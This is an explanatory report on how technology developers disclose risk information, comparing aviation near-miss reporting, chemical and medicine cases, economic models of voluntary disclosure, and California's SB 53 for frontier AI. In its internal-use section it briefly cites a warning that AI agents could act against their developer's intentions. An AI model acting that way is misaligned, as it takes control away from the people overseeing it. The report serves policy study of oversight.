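# Disclosure of Risk Information Held by Technology Developers: Aviation, Chemicals, Medicines and AI

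## What developers know about risk, and who could be told

Risk disclosure means a company telling outsiders about the dangers of its product. *Risk information* is anything a developer knows about how its product can cause harm, including test results, failures in use, injuries and weaknesses in safety features. Laws on aircraft, chemicals and medicines require companies to disclose some of it. Rules for artificial intelligence are newer. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, found that as of July 2025 only China and the European Union had adopted rules requiring companies to report incidents with general-purpose AI, which includes chatbots and other systems that can do many kinds of task. In September 2025, California enacted such a rule in *California SB 53* (2025).

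### Why the developer usually knows first

Suppose a company sells a portable gas heater for indoor use, with a sensor that shuts off the burner if carbon monoxide builds up in the room. Before the first sale, only the company's engineers have run the heater for hundreds of hours. They hold the raw readings, including those from tests that went badly and tests they decided to repeat. After the heater goes on sale, customers complain and dealers return broken units, and the company's service staff may be the only people who can see that fifty separate complaints look like a pattern.

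Of these two channels, complaints are more likely to reach people other than the developer. Wei and Heim cite a European Commission poll in which consumers with a product problem told the retailer or service provider 81% of the time, the manufacturer 26% and a government agency 10%. So a chain of hardware stores could hear about the heater before its maker does. Doctors and poison control centers also see cases that no company sees. The developer's head start is largest before anyone has been harmed, because shops and hospitals have nothing to notice yet.

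Most companies that develop AI models also run the service that people use, so the gap between maker and seller is mostly small. These companies can also anticipate some developments. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) discusses pretraining loss, a score for how well a model compresses text after the first stage of its training. Researchers can use this score to forecast how strong a model will be. Kaplan, the chief science officer of the AI company Anthropic, published the company's own record of the score and remarked that labs rarely share this kind of data.

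### Kinds of risk information

Suppose dust collects in the heater's air intake, and a clogged burner gives off carbon monoxide. That is a *hazard*, which Wei and Heim define as a set of conditions or capabilities that enables a system to cause harm. The hazard exists even before any heater leaves the warehouse.

A *test result* is evidence about a hazard. Suppose the engineers run 40 heaters for 200 hours in a dusty room, and 3 of them exceed the safe level of gas. If the company said only that 37 heaters passed, its statement would be true but would omit the 3 failures, which are what a buyer most needs to know about.

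A *near miss* is an event that could have caused harm but did not. Wei and Heim quote the International Labour Organization's example of a brick that falls off scaffolding and hits nobody. Another example is a family that falls asleep with the heater on, is woken by their own gas alarm, and opens the windows. If the family has no alarm and ends up in the hospital, the event is an *actual harm*.

Another category is the *failed safeguard*. Damp makes the heater's sensor stick, so the burner keeps running when it should stop. Engineers might discover this in a test, or investigators after a poisoning, so the category overlaps with the others. It is worth naming separately because everyone who judged the heater safe was relying on the sensor. If the sensor is faulty, their judgment no longer holds, even if the burner is as good as they thought.

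Outsiders would learn of each kind in a different way. Hazards that have not yet hurt or nearly hurt anyone are found only through deliberate testing, as Wei and Heim point out, whereas incidents come to light when people use the product. A reporter can learn about a poisoning from the hospital, but to learn about the dust, the reporter would have to buy heaters and test them, or get the company to disclose it.

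Near misses are harder to classify. The family with the alarm may never tell anyone what happened, yet near misses are far more common than injuries. Wei and Heim cite a hospital study in which 82% of reported safety incidents did no harm, 18% did minor or temporary harm, and fewer than 1% did major harm. They also cite an estimate that near misses happen up to 300 times as often as harm. Both figures come from health care, so they are only a rough guide to heaters or AI.

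Public records of AI failures show the same gap. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) counted more than 2,000 reports in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms. The paper described the database as limited to tangible harms from systems already in use, excluding vulnerabilities and near misses. The database's definition of an incident does include "near harm" events, but probably few people outside the companies hear of any to submit.

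### Three audiences

Independent experts, people or bodies outside both the developer and the regulator, can check the evidence. Given the heater company's raw readings, an expert could look for errors, rerun the test, or ask whether 200 hours in a dusty room is comparable to three winters in a real apartment. But experts cannot enter a laboratory without permission or order a recall, and they may have to accept limits on what they say in exchange for access. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, faced such limits in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It could share its highest-level conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative for them.

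Regulators have the powers that experts lack. They can demand the test records, fine the company and stop sales. Their weakness is that they have to know what to ask for and understand the answer. Kolt and colleagues write of an information deficit between industry and government, and point to early drafts of the European Union's AI Act, which did not address foundation models at all. (A foundation model is a general-purpose model that others can adapt to many tasks.)

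The legal power to demand information does not guarantee a straight answer either. Wei and Heim recount how American car manufacturers responded to unclear demands from the federal road safety regulator by denying that defects existed and using misleading and confusing language. One manufacturer later recalled vehicles for the same problems the regulator had identified. Some regulators also have a reason not to investigate too closely, because a large number of incident reports can make them look bad.

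The public, which includes journalists and competitors as well as customers, can choose a different heater, sue after an injury, or vote for politicians who promise stricter rules. Most people have neither the time nor the training to read test records, and they cannot make the company answer a follow-up question. Being able to choose another heater also does little to protect people who never bought the product, such as a neighbor whose bedroom shares a vent with it. A description of how to defeat a safeguard cannot be recalled once it is published, whereas a regulator can return a file.

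### Four separate duties

People who call for "transparency" may have any of four obligations in mind, and a law can impose one without the others.

The *duty to find out* would make the heater company run the dust test. Without it, a company that never runs the test has nothing to report and breaks no reporting rule. SB 53 imposes this duty indirectly. A large developer must publish a document describing how it assesses catastrophic risks and then comply with it, so how demanding the tests are depends largely on what the company wrote.

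The *duty to tell a regulator* covers what the company already knows. The California law requires AI developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. These reports are exempt from the state's public records law, so a company can meet the duty without the public learning anything about the particular case.

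The *duty to let outsiders verify* means giving an independent party enough access to check the company's claims. For the heater, that could mean handing over the raw readings and a few units to take apart. SB 53 requires a large developer to describe its approach to using third parties and to say to what extent outside evaluators took part in its assessments, but it does not require the developer to give any of them access. Some access is voluntary. Anthropic says in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it plans to host evaluators from several organizations and give them access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams.

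The *duty to publish* puts information in front of everyone, but publishing information often does not verify it. Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI* gives an example. The AI company OpenAI published the results of its biological risk tests on its model o1-preview. An independent analyst who read them could not tell whether the model met OpenAI's own definition of "high risk", and was not sure that OpenAI could tell either. In the METR assessment, by contrast, outsiders examined evidence that the public cannot see.

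### Voluntary, mandatory, confidential, anonymous

Reporting is *mandatory* when a government or other authority requires it and failure to report can bring a penalty. It is *voluntary* when a person or company generally faces no formal consequence for not reporting. Mandatory rules mostly cover serious harm, according to Wei and Heim, while systems for near misses tend to be voluntary.

Reporting systems also differ in who learns the reporter's name. If a technician at the heater company reports seeing the sensor stick, an *open* system reveals the technician's name to everyone who receives the report. In a *confidential* system, a few trusted people know the name and keep it to themselves. In an *anonymous* system, only the technician knows who sent the report. Anonymity protects best against retaliation, but investigators may be unable to ask the technician follow-up questions, such as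 how damp the room was.

The word "confidential" causes confusion because it has two uses. Confidential reporting protects a person's identity, whereas a confidentiality claim protects a company's information. A company making such a claim may be willing to reveal that it filed a report but want the contents kept from the public, usually as a trade secret. SB 53 allows a version of this claim in the documents that developers must publish. Developers may redact what is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as those same concerns permit, and keep the full text for five years.

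### The vocabulary of AI

An AI *model* is a system that computes an output from its input. Its behavior depends on its weights, the numerical values that training adjusts. An *agent* is a model with software that lets it take actions over many steps, such as running commands on a computer or using websites, with limited human direction. The same kinds of risk information apply fairly well to AI. For example, a model's ability to help with a cyberattack is a hazard. Wei and Heim describe a near miss in which a model makes a political deepfake for a user, but social media platforms remove it before it spreads.

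Testing a model is usually called *evaluation*. Open Philanthropy, a funder of AI research, uses the word for the whole process of measuring performance, including the tasks, the test conditions and the grading. Some evaluations are sets of questions, while others are closer to experiments. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes an evaluation for biological weapons in which novices simulate the main steps, some with the model's help and some without. The difference between the two groups' success rates is an estimate of how much the model helps.

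Developers publish results like these in a *system card*, a report on a model's abilities, tests and safeguards. A *safety framework* is a developer's more general published policy on how it assesses and limits severe risks. It typically lists in advance the abilities that would call for stronger precautions. SB 53 calls this document a "frontier AI framework" and requires large developers to write and follow one.

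*Internal use* means a developer's use of a model inside the company, including use before public release and use of models that are never released. According to *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, companies increasingly use highly capable models to automate AI research, with limited outside oversight. *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, warns in particular that people inside the company could misuse a model and that agents could act against their developer's intentions. The California law requires a public report only when a developer makes a model available to third parties. For internal use, a large developer instead sends the state a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that it sets.

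A *frontier developer* is a company that trains the most capable models. Lawmakers need a measurable threshold, so SB 53 applies to anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a foundation model using more than 10^26 (a hundred trillion trillion) arithmetic operations. The total includes later rounds of training. A *large* frontier developer also has, together with its affiliates, annual revenue above $500 million.

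Some models that advanced the frontier already fall below this threshold, according to Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology news site, reports his statement that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Anthropic's figure already includes the later rounds of training, as *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) notes on LessWrong, so counting those rounds does not bring the models above the threshold. Under SB 53, a company with even one model above the threshold remains a frontier developer, but it must report incidents only for models above the threshold. For its other models, the law only encourages reports. McCandlish said that since June Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10^25, a tenth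 of the present one, and that the change would probably affect Anthropic more than most other developers.

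## Arguments for and against requiring disclosure

In 1981 two economists each argued that, under certain conditions, companies would reveal what they know without being required to. A duty to disclose would then add little. Economists call this argument *unraveling*, and it is the main theoretical case for leaving disclosure to companies.

### The unraveling argument

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, used a box of apples to show how little sellers achieve by being vague. The seller knows how many apples are in the closed box, which could hold any number from 0 to 100. The law forbids lying, but the seller may say nothing or say something vague and true, such as "at least six". A buyer who hears this should conclude that the box holds exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said "at least seven" and charged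 more. A buyer who hears nothing should assume that the box is empty. A seller who expects buyers to reason like this does best by giving the exact number.

Grossman distinguished a law against lying from a law that requires particular disclosures. He found that the ban on lying is enough if buyers assume the worst about whatever a seller withholds. His result holds even for a company with a monopoly on a new product, which buyers tend to know least about.

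The same reasoning applies to safety. Suppose makers of gas heaters have safety scores spread evenly from 0 (most dangerous) to 1 (safest), and buyers pay according to the safety they expect. If only makers above 0.9 publish their scores, buyers will value every silent maker at the silent group's average, 0.45. Makers between 0.45 and 0.9 then gain by publishing. Once they do, the silent group's average drops to about 0.23, so makers above that level publish too. This continues until all but the very worst have published. Smith, in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, works through the same steps with students' grades.

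Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, modeled a salesman who can conceal data but cannot falsify them. He suggested that such models also fit a regulated firm trying to influence its regulator. If the regulator can detect any withholding, its best strategy is "extreme skepticism", assuming that anything the firm withholds is very bad news. The firm's best response is to disclose everything.

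These arguments hold only under three demanding conditions. First, outsiders must be able to check what the company discloses. Grossman contrasts the weight of a diamond, which anyone can verify, with a doctor's claim to be the best ulcer doctor in the world. Second, the people at risk must be the people whose money the company wants. A neighbor who is exposed to the risk but buys nothing from the company can distrust it without costing it a sale. Third, outsiders must know that the company has the evidence, as buyers in Grossman's example know that the seller has counted the apples.

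### When outsiders cannot tell who has evidence

A heater company that says nothing about dust might be hiding a bad result or might never have run the test. In *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, Dye (1985) offered two theories of why managers withhold information whose release would not harm the business. One, as Smith presents it, starts from the possibility that a manager has no information and cannot prove that.

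Take the heater makers again, and let *p* be the share that have no evidence about their own safety. Their true scores average 0.5. Makers with evidence publish a score above some threshold *T* and stay silent below it. Buyers cannot tell an untested maker from one with a bad result, so they value every silent maker at the average of the whole silent group. A maker exactly at the threshold gains nothing by publishing and loses nothing, so *T* must equal that average:

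*T* = [0.5*p* + (1 − *p*)*T* × *T*/2] / [*p* + (1 − *p*)*T*]

The numerator adds up the scores of the untested makers and of the tested makers below the threshold, and the denominator counts those makers. The solution is *T* = √*p* / (1 + √*p*). If half of the makers hold evidence, those scoring below about 0.41 stay silent. If nine in ten do, the threshold falls to about 0.24.

| Makers that hold evidence | Those with evidence stay silent below | Share of all makers hiding a result | Share of silent makers hiding a result |
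|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.41 | 21% | 29% |
| 90% | 0.24 | 22% | 68% |
| 99% | 0.09 | 9% | 90% |

Raising the share of makers that test from half to nine in ten hardly changes how many hide a result. Those that do hide one are more dangerous, with an average safety score of 0.12 instead of 0.21, and buyers still overrate them. Untested makers also lose, because buyers value them at 0.41 in the first case and 0.24 in the second, when their true average is 0.5.

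Companies may also stay silent because disclosure would harm them, for example by revealing a trade secret to competitors. Smith also covers this case. If publishing harms each heater maker by the equivalent of 0.1 on the safety scale, makers below 0.2 stay silent even when everyone knows that they have results. He suggests that such harm is the more likely explanation when managers clearly have the information, and that Dye's model may suit cases such as clinical trials, where outsiders do not know when results arrive. Both explanations probably apply to AI developers, because rivals could learn from detailed test results and outsiders often do not know which tests a company has run.

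A law can help with Dye's problem because a government has ways to find out what a company knows. Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, point out that the state can issue subpoenas and compel testimony under oath, which a private auditor cannot do. A law could instead require every maker to test its heaters for dust. If everyone knew that the makers had all done so, *p* would be zero and silence would again look like an admission.

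### What AI companies disclose by choice

Until recently, almost no laws required AI companies to disclose risks, so their behavior is a rough test of the theory. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators of what they tell the public. The average score was 40.69, down from 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image company Midjourney each scored 14.

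Part of the fall may come from a change in how transparency was measured. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* notes that the 2025 edition was the first to update the original indicators. However, some companies did withdraw information. AI21 Labs, one of the top three, disclosed in 2024 how much computing power and energy it used for training, but did not in 2025. Among the six companies that Wan and colleagues had scored every year since 2023, Meta fell from first place to last and OpenAI from second to fifth.

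Under the unraveling theory, companies with good news should compete to publish it, which pushes the others to disclose too. But the five members of the Frontier Model Forum in the index (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) ranked in the exact middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that these companies want to avoid an embarrassing score but gain little from a high one. The top three companies all sell mainly to businesses. According to Stanford CRFM's project website, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, such companies earned around five times as many points as the others for disclosing how they build their models. Business customers may be closer to Grossman's alert buyers, since they can ask questions before signing a contract.

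The overall score is only loose evidence of how much companies disclose about risk, because the index also covers subjects such as water use and the company's organization chart. Five of its indicators concern a model's risks, and five concern the measures against them. Most companies publish some risk evaluations, but often without the detail outsiders need to repeat them. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with its test questions, which would show whether a model had already seen the answers.

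Safety frameworks, the published policies on severe risks, did worse. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded 12 of them against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. The standard is hard for a young industry, but a company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 51%, so companies could close much of the gap by adopting commitments that other AI companies have already made. The grades measure only written commitments, and a company may do more or less than it wrote down.

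The frameworks are worded so loosely that outsiders can hold companies to little in them. Most use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major decisions such as pausing development, and several measure risk relative to what competitors do. Promises to tell the government also vary in strength. The Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident Reporting & Government Notifications* (2025) quotes Anthropic's promise that it "will notify" a US government body if a model needs protections stronger than ASL-2, the company's second safety level. Google writes in its framework that it "aims to share information" with the appropriate authorities when a model reaches a critical level of ability and poses a serious risk that the company has not reduced.

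Companies have also published system cards late or not at all. In 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before it published the model's safety results, and OpenAI released GPT-4.1 with no system card. Transformer reported both cases and noted that Google may not have broken the letter of its promise to the White House, which set no deadline. During those weeks, outsiders could not tell whether Google had run any safety tests on the new model. This is the uncertainty in Dye's model, which suggests why a missing report did not carry the penalty that unraveling requires.

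On June 4, 2024, current and former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind published an open letter, often called the "right to warn" letter. Computer Weekly's *AI firms can’t be trusted to voluntarily share risk information* quotes it at length. The signatories wrote that AI companies hold substantial private information about what their systems can do, how well the safeguards work and how serious the risks are. They said the companies had only weak obligations to share some of this with governments and none to share it with the public. "We do not think they can all be relied upon to share it voluntarily," they wrote.

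The letter's signatories also explained how companies can keep risk information from outsiders. Broad confidentiality agreements stopped employees from raising concerns with anyone except the company. Ordinary whistleblower laws gave little help because they cover illegal acts, and creating many of the risks was not yet illegal. SB 53 later partly addressed this gap. The signatories asked companies to drop agreements that forbid criticism over risks and to set up an anonymous way for employees to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent organization. Until that existed, they wanted employees to remain free to raise concerns publicly.

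OpenAI answered that it already had an anonymous hotline and a safety committee that included board members. It also warned that leaks about its technology could help malicious actors. That risk is a fair reason to be careful about who receives information, but it does not justify keeping the information from a regulator.

### Four ways to manage risk information

A company can do more with a result than publish or hide it. Ezell and Bucknall's *Harmful Information Management Practices in Frontier AI Development* draws on the history of tobacco, medicines and chemicals to sort the practices into four types.

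A company can influence which information exists by choosing what to study and how. Stelling and colleagues graded companies' frameworks, and most companies scored near zero on commitments to look for risks nobody had yet identified. The companies concentrated on categories they had chosen in advance, such as biological weapons and cyberattacks.

A company can control who sees its risk information, both inside and outside the company. The confidentiality agreements described in the "right to warn" letter restricted what employees could share. The US Environmental Protection Agency accused the chemical company DuPont of withholding findings on the chemical PFOA from the agency.

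Selective disclosure can affect how much people trust the evidence. If a company reports a good test score but not the overlap between the test and the training data, it encourages readers to trust the score more than may be warranted. Peter Wildeford of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy told Transformer that AI companies both do the homework and grade it.

Finally, a company can avoid *acknowledging the risk*, even when it has the evidence. American carmakers did this when they denied defects to the road safety regulator. Vague definitions make this easier. Every framework that Stelling and colleagues examined scored below 25% on defining how much risk the company would accept, and many thresholds used words such as "severe" without a stated way to measure them. A company with such a threshold can get a worrying result and still conclude that the model has not crossed it.

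A duty to publish mainly affects who sees the information. Ezell and Bucknall therefore list seven kinds of remedy, including outside risk assessments, protection for whistleblowers, limits on confidentiality and compulsory experiments. Compulsory experiments would cover companies that never ran the relevant test, and outside assessments would make it harder for a company to interpret a bad result favourably.

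### Companies might stop looking

Requiring companies to disclose what they learn about their products' risks gives them a reason not to investigate those risks. Polinsky and Shavell built a model in which each firm can pay for a test that shows how much harm its product will cause. If disclosure is voluntary, a firm that runs the test can publish a good result and withhold a bad one. Mandatory disclosure removes that choice, so the test is worth less to the firm and fewer firms run one.

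The heater example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose again that half of the makers hold evidence. With no duty to disclose, a maker that has not tested earns about 0.41, the value that buyers place on silence. A maker that tests earns about 0.59 on average, because it publishes any score above 0.41 and otherwise stays silent. Testing pays as long as it costs less than the difference. If the state can enforce a duty to disclose, buyers know that a silent maker has not tested, so they value it at 0.5. A maker that tests also earns 0.5 on average, because good and bad results cancel out, so it loses money if the test costs anything.

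In Polinsky and Shavell's own model, a test has some value to the firm even when it must disclose the result, because it can adjust its price once it knows that result. In the simple case where demand falls in a straight line as the price rises, the firm captures exactly half of the test's value to society, so it will skip some tests that would have been worth running. Either mandatory or voluntary disclosure can leave society better off, and Polinsky and Shavell could not find a simple condition that determines which.

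The objection is serious, but in the model, voluntary disclosure is beneficial only because the extra tests show that some products are safer than buyers had thought, and more people buy them. The bad results from the same tests stay secret. The model also includes no bystanders and no regulator that could order a repair in response to a bad result. If a hazard could injure thousands of people who never bought the product, the bad results are more useful than the good ones.

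One remedy is to require testing as well as disclosure. Polinsky and Shavell agree that if a government could control testing perfectly, it should also require companies to reveal what they learned. In practice, regulators know too little to design tests well. The US rules they cite made bicycle companies test brakes with a 150-pound rider but not a heavier one. Mattress companies had to test their products against a flame for 30 minutes but not check whether the smoke was poisonous. A regulator writing test rules for AI would have the same trouble with abilities nobody has seen yet.

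Another remedy is *strict liability*, under which a company pays for the harm its product causes however careful it was. Buyers who expect full compensation do not need to know the risk, so in the basic model a duty to disclose makes no difference. The company still wants to know the risk, because its price has to cover the compensation it expects to pay. If customers can take precautions, it also has a reason to publish unfavourable findings, since careful customers reduce the compensation it owes. Liability for negligence does not have this effect, because a company that took proper care owes nothing. These arguments assume that the company can pay, but the damage from a catastrophe could exceed its assets.

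AI companies also have commercial reasons to run some of the tests. A model that finds flaws in software is useful to the people who maintain the software as well as to attackers, so its developer will want to measure that ability anyway. The tests most at risk of not being run are expensive ones with no commercial use, such as the biological weapons trials with novices. For those tests in particular, a duty to disclose results should probably come with a duty to run the tests.

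### Readers might ignore or misread what they receive

The best-known critics of mandatory disclosure, the law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider, argued in *More Than You Wanted to Know* (2014) that it rarely achieves what lawmakers want. It relies on ordinary people studying loan documents, medical consent forms and online terms, usually for decisions they seldom make. Most people skip the material, and many of those who read it misunderstand it. Each new notice also leaves less attention for the others. Lawmakers still like disclosure because it costs the government little and looks like action, so it can take the place of rules that would protect people better.

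This describes consumer notices well, and a system card is no easier to read. But inattentive readers are also a problem for voluntary disclosure, because unraveling works only if people notice a company's silence and assume the worst. *Products Liability, Signaling and Disclosure* presents an economic model in which some customers always assume that a product is safe. In the model, even a small share of such customers raises the profits of both safer and less safe products and weakens the incentive to disclose voluntarily.

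A better reply is that specialists can read the disclosures for everyone else. Stelling and colleagues read 12 long policies and gave 780 grades, each with quotations and reasons, which a journalist or an investor can use without reading the policies. Specialists can also misread a document, or find that it contains too little to judge, as happened with OpenAI's biological risk tests on o1-preview. Disclosures for specialists therefore have to include what they need to reach a verdict, such as the threshold, the test conditions and the failures, even if this makes the document harder for others to read.

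### Agencies might lack the skill to use it

In *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, Guha, Lawrence and colleagues (2024) argue that disclosure works only when an agency has the expertise and staff to identify the relevant information and verify it. They add that a rule may require information that nobody can collect, or put a disproportionate burden on the companies it covers. A regulation that ignores these limits may be only "window dressing". It could also do harm if people assume that an agency has checked documents it has merely filed.

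Guha and colleagues use biological weapons as their main example of how regulators can focus on the wrong risk. In 2023, researchers at MIT reported that chatbots had given students information relevant to causing a pandemic, which led to calls for strict controls on language models. Guha and colleagues found that browsing Wikipedia produced substantially similar pointers. An agency without the skill to make that comparison could have focused on chatbots when controls on laboratories and suppliers would have done more.

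The comparison soon went out of date. By 2025, Transformer reported, Anthropic and OpenAI were warning that their models were "on the cusp" of helping non-experts create such weapons. A regulator needed skill to see that the case for early alarm was weak, and fresh test results, many of them held by the companies, to see that the situation had changed. Withholding those results from an agency until it is competent would make it harder for the agency to get there, since people learn to judge evidence partly by working with it.

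Agencies can also borrow expertise from independent evaluators while they build their own. A lack of expertise is not a reason to prefer the other main proposals to disclosure, because Guha and colleagues find that registration, licensing and auditing of AI face similar feasibility problems. Licensing is arguably harder for an agency, which would have to decide before release whether a model was safe enough. Governments should therefore ask companies for a limited set of facts that the agency's staff can check, and pay for enough staff to check them.

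## Confidential reports of aviation near misses

On December 1, 1974, Trans World Airlines (TWA) Flight 514 hit a mountain in Virginia on its approach to Dulles International Airport, near Washington. All 92 people aboard died. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and landed safely. United warned its own pilots, but nobody warned TWA's pilots.

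The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American air accidents, found that the pilots and the controller had misunderstood each other. According to its *Aircraft Accident Report Trans World Airlines, 727-231, Berryville, Virginia* (1975), the controller cleared the flight for its approach 44 miles from the airport and gave no minimum altitude. The captain took this as permission to descend to 1,800 feet. He noticed the chart showed a minimum of 3,400 feet for part of the route, talked it over with the crew, and decided he could still go lower. The airplane hit the slope at about 1,670 feet.

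United knew about its own near miss because it had promised its pilots in January 1974 that they could report safety problems without giving their names or facing punishment. (The NTSB did not name the airline; the name comes from NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*.) After the October report, United contacted the Dulles control tower. Its representative believed afterwards that controllers would now give the clearance closer to the airport and watch flights on radar when they had time. United also asked several of its pilots to read the chart, and they all read it correctly. So it saw no need to make recommendations to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates aviation and runs air traffic control. It reminded its crews that the words "cleared for approach" generally left them on their own.

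According to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026), airlines lacked a way to pass such a warning to one another. That is only part of the explanation, because the FAA already knew about the problem. In July 1970 TWA itself had written to the agency about clearances that gave no altitude, and called the situation potentially disastrous. The FAA cautioned its controllers that December, then cancelled the notice the following June. The NTSB listed the FAA's failure to act in time as a contributing cause of the crash.

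Witnesses also told the investigators that pilots and controllers kept quiet about unsafe conditions because they feared punishment. They recommended a reporting system with immunity.

### How the reporting system works

The FAA started a reporting program in May 1975, and NASA took it over in April 1976 as the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS). The FAA recognized that its power to fine pilots and suspend their licenses "would discourage the aviation community from trusting and using the new program", according to a statement quoted in *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*, an article from the pilots' association AOPA. The FAA helps pay for the system, but NASA cannot punish the people who file reports.

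Anyone involved in aviation can file a report, including mechanics, flight attendants and drone operators. NASA says it now generally receives more than 10,000 reports a month, and the total since 1976 has passed 2.3 million. In February 2026, a fairly quiet month, it received 8,846 reports, of which a little over half came from airline and air taxi pilots and 3% from air traffic controllers.

Two analysts read each report within five working days. They group reports about the same event and may telephone the reporter with questions. The reporter's name and address are on a strip at the top of the form. NASA stamps the strip with the date, returns it to the reporter and removes the name and address from its records. It later destroys the original report. Reports that the analysts select for fuller study go into a public database without names.

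The returned strip is the reporter's proof for claiming immunity. Federal regulations bar the FAA from using ASRS reports in enforcement, but the agency may learn of a violation in some other way, such as from radar. It can then still record the violation, but it will not impose a fine or a suspension if four conditions hold:

- The violation was inadvertent.
- It did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence.
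- The FAA has not found the person in violation during the previous five years.
- The person can prove that they sent NASA a written report within 10 days of the violation, or of when they knew or should have known about it.

The immunity does not cover deliberate rule-breaking or accidents, so it mainly encourages pilots to report mistakes that did no serious harm.

When a report describes a continuing hazard, such as a confusing procedure or a faulty navigation aid, NASA sends a description without names to an organization that can fix it. NASA cannot order anyone to act on these warnings. It issues urgent ones as Alert Bulletins and less urgent ones as For Your Information notices, and discusses some of them with the FAA in a monthly teleconference. In 2023, Los Angeles airport agreed after receiving a notice to enlarge and move a painted X, so that pilots would not mistake a piece of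 pavement for one in use. NASA has issued more than 8,150 alerts, about one for every 280 reports.

NASA says ASRS contributed considerably to the 1981 "sterile cockpit" rule, which bans nonessential cockpit activity during critical parts of a flight. NASA also acknowledges that nobody can know how many accidents the system has prevented.

### What the reports cannot show

Reports to the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) cannot be used to measure how often near misses happen, because they cover only the events that somebody noticed and chose to report. Suppose an airport has 100 near misses in one year and pilots report 10% of them, producing 10 reports. If it has 50 the next year and pilots report 30%, the number of reports rises to 15 even though near misses have halved.

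In its first years ASRS received about 400 reports a month. It now receives some 25 times as many, although flying has not become 25 times as dangerous. A fall in reports is also hard to interpret. The Air Charter Safety Foundation runs a similar voluntary program for smaller operators, and its *ASAP Mid Year Safety Review* (2025) recorded a drop from 210 reports in January to 146 in June. The foundation suggested that the cause might be winter weather, safer flying, better training or simply less reporting. The aviation news outlet AIN (2025) thought that less reporting could be the more likely explanation, because ASRS volumes had stayed high.

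Coverage can be very good when an event is hard to miss. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that the FAA's reporting systems captured 91% of collisions between commercial aircraft and wildlife. Pilots usually know when they have hit a goose, but a pilot who passes close to a helicopter at night may never see it.

Reports can explain why two aircraft came close. For example, a controller may have been doing two jobs at once or a pilot may have misread a chart, which a radar track would not show.

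### Duties to report

Aviation also has compulsory reporting. Under section 21.3 of the US aviation regulations, a manufacturer must tell the FAA about a defect that it determines has caused, or could cause, any of a list of dangerous events, such as certain fires. The deadline is generally 24 hours after that determination, so it depends on the company's own judgment, which matters for Boeing's dealings with the FAA over the 737 MAX. A mechanic who is worried about a defect can report it to ASRS without waiting for the employer to make that determination.

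In the European Union, Regulation 376/2014 requires pilots, controllers, maintenance engineers and people who design or build aircraft, among others, to report listed safety events within 72 hours. Their organization must pass the report to the authorities within another 72 hours. If its analysis finds an actual or potential safety risk, it must send the authorities preliminary results within 30 days and, normally, final results within three months. Employers may not penalize staff for what they report, and governments generally may not bring proceedings over unintentional violations that they learn about only from these reports. These protections do not cover willful misconduct or severe disregard of an obvious risk. EU countries must also run voluntary reporting systems for events outside the compulsory list.

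The EU law is meant to reconcile learning from mistakes with holding people accountable for them, two aims that Wei and Heim find usually conflict. Someone who expects a fine has a reason not to report mistakes. The FAA mostly pursues the two aims separately. It has at least eight voluntary programs for different groups of workers, alongside compulsory ones. For example, before their shift ends, air traffic controllers must report any suspected loss of the required distance between aircraft.

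### The 2025 collision near Washington

On the evening of January 29, 2025, a US Army helicopter and an American Airlines jet operated by PSA Airlines collided over the Potomac River near Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport. All 67 people aboard died. The helicopter was flying along Route 4, which passed beneath the path of airplanes landing on runway 33. According to the NTSB's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), a helicopter at 200 feet, the route's limit, could pass about 75 feet below a landing airplane even if both pilots followed the charts exactly. The helicopter was above the limit that night, and the aircraft collided at about 278 feet.

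The FAA had drawn the route, employed the controllers and collected the radar data. The regulator had therefore created the risk and held most of the evidence about it, as a manufacturer usually does. The NTSB collected the following counts of close encounters between airplanes and helicopters near the airport. The periods differ, and some events may appear in more than one row.

| Source | Period | Events | Average per month |
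|---|---|---|---|
| ASRS reports | 1988–2024 | 33 | 0.07 |
| Controllers' mandatory reports | March 2013–March 2024 | 90 | 0.7 |
| Pilots' voluntary reports through airline programs | February 2020–October 2024 | 85 | 1.5 |
| Radar: within 1,500 feet horizontally and 200 feet vertically | October 2021–December 2024 | 85 | 2.2 |
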